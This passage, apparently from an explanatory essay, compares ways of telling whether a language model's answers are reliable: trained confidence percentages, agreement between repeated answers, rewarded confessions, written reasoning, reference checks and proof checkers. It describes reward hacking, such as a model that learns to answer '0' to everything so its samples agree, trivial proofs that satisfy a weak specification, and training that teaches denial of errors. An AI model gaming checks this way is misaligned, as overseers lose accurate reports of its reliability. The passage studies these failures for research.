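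Wu and colleagues' results on SimpleQA show the same pattern. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 even though the model was trained only on maths, and they describe calibration as a skill that a model can learn separately from facts. But the model got only 6% of the questions right, so a calibration error of 0.46 suggests its stated confidence averaged about 50%. A reader could reasonably use its percentages to decide which answers to check first, but not take them at face value.

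The main objection to this kind of training is that it requires known answers. Maths problems and trivia have answer keys, but many of the questions people ask a chatbot don't, and nobody grades the model's confidence percentages once it is in use. Later training on readers' approval could also undo the calibration. Leng and colleagues found that ordinary reward models prefer high stated confidence whether or not the answer is good.

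A single confidence percentage also doesn't show which part of a long answer is wrong. Wu and colleagues had their model give a confidence for each step of a maths solution, although they could grade only the final answer. They first multiplied the step confidences to get a confidence for the whole solution. This left individual steps overconfident, because ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, which is already suitably low for a wrong solution.

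Wu and colleagues then used the lowest confidence among the steps instead, which encouraged the model to mark its weakest step. The AUROC for individual steps was 0.79 with this method, compared with 0.62 for the untrained model. It might also help to locate one invented reference among nineteen real ones, but they tested it only on maths.

Percentages also have a practical disadvantage, because people seldom ask for them. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways released models express uncertainty. For GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, the calibration error was 0.48 for its usual wording, 0.34 when the prompt told it to hedge if unsure, and 0.29 for stated percentages. Measuring how much repeated answers agreed gave the lowest error, 0.26.

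### Agreement between repeated answers

Asking a model the same question several times can reveal guessing without an answer key. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Each answer looks confident on its own, but the disagreement between them shows that the model was guessing.

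Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a widely used measure. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes it, a program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong to one group. In its simplest form the measure is

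semantic entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all mean the same, the entropy is 0. If they fall into groups of five, three and two, it is 1.03, and if all ten differ, it is 2.30. Farquhar and colleagues aimed the method only at arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it, and the entropy will be low.

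A simpler check needs only two answers. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 experiment, each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then judged whether its answers were consistent and declined to answer if they were not. The scores at penalties of 0 and 1 imply these shares of right and wrong answers:

| | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
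| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors from three of the models. That is far more than the quarter of errors that contained a hedge when Sadi and colleagues tested other models on other questions. The check removed only a third of Claude's errors. Claude had already declined about a third of the questions, so most of its remaining errors may have been ones it repeated. The check also lowered accuracy in every case, so developers who compete on accuracy have a reason not to use it.

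Consistent errors are the main weakness of checking whether a model's repeated answers agree, and training can make them more common. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, this check separated right from wrong answers fairly well in base models but hardly at all in post-trained ones, even though the training had not rewarded agreement.

Rewarding agreement between samples directly is worse. Suppose a model gives a particular wrong answer 45% of the time, the right answer 40% of the time and other answers 15% of the time. A developer without an answer key gives one point to any answer that matches the most common one. With the ideal formula for training and β = 0.5, the wrong answer's share rises to 86% and the right answer's falls to 10%. Two samples now agree about 75% of the time, up from less than 40%, so the model looks much more reliable even though it is right far less often.

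The same reward would have improved accuracy if the correct answer had been the most common one. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

A model can also learn to give the same answer to every question, so that its samples always agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on science problems, rewarding agreement among its samples. After 846 training steps, the model answered "0" both to a question about the mass of sugar in a solution and to one about the top speed of a wheel. Every sample agreed, so both answers earned full reward. The model's working contained the correct results, 68.4 grams and a formula for the speed, but the model discarded them at the end.

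Agreement among a model's answers is a useful sign of reliability as long as developers don't reward it in training. Even then, it can only show that the answer is stable.

### Separate rewards for admitting errors

Another approach is to ask the model afterwards whether it did anything wrong. Training that penalizes a model for admitting errors can teach it to deny them. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a news report, describes how Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded admissions separately. For part of the training, they rewarded GPT-5 Thinking for its answers as usual. For the rest, they asked it for a "confession" after it had answered. The confession had to list the instructions and goals that applied to the answer, describe how well the answer met them and mention anything unclear. A reward model scored the confession only for completeness and accuracy.

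Across five tests of fabrication, the report gives these averages:

| | Admitted a fabrication | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained one | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The figures add up to 95.3%, and the report doesn't explain the remainder. As a detector of fabrications, the confession has a recall of 93%, a precision of 78% and a false positive rate of 21%. It misses few fabrications, but about one in five admissions is false. Fabrications were unusually common in these tests, so precision would probably be lower in everyday use.

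Rewarding honesty separately removes one reason to hide an error, but the reward is only as accurate as its grader. If the reward model can't recognize an invented reference, the language model gains no reward by admitting it. The report also relays the researchers' warning that a model can't disclose an error it hasn't detected. A wrong date that a model has learned and repeats every time is likely to escape this check too.

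*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises a different concern, that confession training could in theory make the model's ordinary work worse because it changes the same parameters that work relies on. Its method puts the honest reporter in a separate set of added parameters, which the developer switches off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't affect that answer.

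When training doesn't reward a model for admitting failure, how often it does so afterwards is surprisingly random. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used a puzzle that involves combining four numbers arithmetically to reach a target. They first taught a small Qwen model to report its failures, then trained it with rewards for solving puzzles but not for reporting failures. They repeated the second stage 20 times. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

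The average share fell only slightly, from 68% at the start to 63%, and ten of the runs ended above the starting level. Training for correct answers had not steadily reduced the habit, as we might expect if tells disappear. But the habit had not reliably persisted either, since Feng and colleagues could move the share from 19% to 85% just by changing how the hardware grouped its calculations, which alters only tiny rounding errors.

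The instability also affected a phrase unrelated to failure. When a model was taught to write "Thanks for the question" without any rule for when to use it, the phrase ended up in anywhere from none to 90% of answers. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end. Evidently, a habit that the reward neither requires nor forbids can drift a long way by chance. This is another reason not to draw conclusions about a tell from a single release of a model.

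When a model doesn't admit a failure, the omission is also hard to interpret, because in the format Feng and colleagues studied, it could apparently result from a missing paragraph break. They found that inserting the blank line that normally came before a report made admissions more frequent, but adding a message that the attempt was wrong did not make them more consistent.

A KL penalty applied only to failed answers made admissions more consistent between runs. It cut the standard deviation from 19 to 9 percentage points, though the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation fell from 28 to 9 points and the solving rate rose slightly. Rewarding admissions directly also worked in the researchers' programming tests, but only if the model still made some, because training can't reinforce a report that never appears in the samples.

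These were small models on artificial tasks, and tests with the Gemma and Phi families did not show the same large spread. But a developer who relies on models admitting their mistakes should check that they still do so after every training run, because a model can score well on the task without admitting its mistakes.

### Written reasoning

A model's written reasoning can contain warnings that its answer lacks, such as the words "guess" and "stuck", which Vanhoyweghen and colleagues linked to errors. These warnings should last where a model has to write out its steps to solve a problem, because leaving the steps out would make it less accurate. But the UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so fewer problems require written steps.

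The reasoning that remains can also contradict the answer, as when the Qwen model worked out 68.4 grams but answered "0". In that case the working was more reliable than the answer. But penalizing words of doubt could remove them without making the model any less uncertain, so written reasoning should be monitored but not scored in training. A lack of written reasoning doesn't indicate that the model found the question easy.

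### References that exist and references that support the claim

Anyone can check a reference against a source outside the model, whereas percentages and confessions come from the model whose reliability is in question. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, and placed the work at Carnegie Mellon in 2002, Harvard in 2005 and MIT in 2007. All the titles and years were wrong. Readers couldn't detect these errors from the wording, but they could by checking a library catalogue.

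Kalai and colleagues proved, for a simplified setting, that the share of facts of a given kind that a model gets wrong after its first stage of training should be at least the share that appear only once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This theory doesn't quite predict fabricated references, which have been a prominent problem even though publications usually appear in many places, including other papers and their authors' web pages. In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. If so, the remedy is to look references up in a database.

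Readers can quickly check whether a cited paper exists, and no wording can hide that it doesn't. Suppose a report has 20 references and 3 are invented. Looking up 5 at random finds at least one invented reference 60% of the time, and looking up 10 does so 89% of the time. Software can look up all 20. But few readers make even a small effort to check. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people looked at the links for only about one in ten answers with citations.

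A model can cite a real paper for an invented claim, so the next check is whether the paper supports the claim. This requires a reader who understands both. A judge model can check thousands of answers, but it makes mistakes. Wong and colleagues found that training against one judge can produce text that misleads other judges too. A careful person is harder to exploit, but takes far longer to check each answer.

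A supporting source can also be wrong, even if a signed record shows who issued it. It may be outdated, or the model may have cited the one paper that supports its claim and ignored ten that don't. Readers who check that a source supports a claim must therefore still judge whether the source is reliable. Checking is still progress, because the source usually has a named author and other people can criticize it.

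Giving a model a search tool helps but doesn't remove the reason to guess. Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a benchmark counting only right answers still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends that medical systems compose their answers from approved sources, so that they can refuse to answer when those sources contain no evidence. This works only if the developer treats refusing as better than giving a wrong answer.

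### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics and software allow a much stricter check. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. The proof's style, tone and author don't affect the result. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but checking one takes a computer little time, so a developer can reward a model for accepted proofs on a large scale. To get that reward, the model has to learn to prove things.

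The checker guarantees only the statement it checked. For example, a proof might show that a program running one task at a time can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That proof wouldn't cover larger inputs or several tasks running at once, and it wouldn't show that the program's answers are correct.

A reward for accepted proofs could therefore go wrong if the statement being proved is too weak. For example, a developer might ask a model to write a program that sorts a list and to prove that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list is never out of order. The developer also needs to require that the output contains the same items as the input. If the model can choose the statement, the easiest way to earn the reward may be to prove something trivial, so a person should set the statement or at least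 read it carefully.

Most of what chatbots write has no formal statement to prove, so a reader who doubts the date of a treaty, for example, still needs a historical source.

### The signals compared

| Signal | What it shows | What it costs to fake | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage trained with a proper scoring rule | How likely the model is to be right, on questions like those in training | Reward, whenever a developer has the answer; nothing once the model is in use | Percentages can be far too high on unfamiliar subjects |
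| Agreement between repeated answers | Whether the answer is stable | Little, if agreement earns reward | The model repeats the same error, or gives one answer to everything |
| Separately rewarded confession | Errors that the model can recognize | Reward, if the grader can spot a false confession | Errors that neither the model nor the grader knows about |
| Written reasoning | Some of the steps and doubts behind an answer | Accuracy, but only where the model needs to write its steps down | The model solves the problem without writing them, or its answer doesn't follow from them |
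| Reference that exists | That the cited document is real | Little for a model with a search tool | A real document attached to an invented claim |
| Reference that supports the claim | That someone else has made the claim | Finding a false or misleading source, or fooling the checker | The source is wrong or unrepresentative |
| Machine-checked proof | That the exact statement follows from its assumptions | A flaw in the checker or its assumptions | The statement is too weak, or isn't the one the reader cares about |
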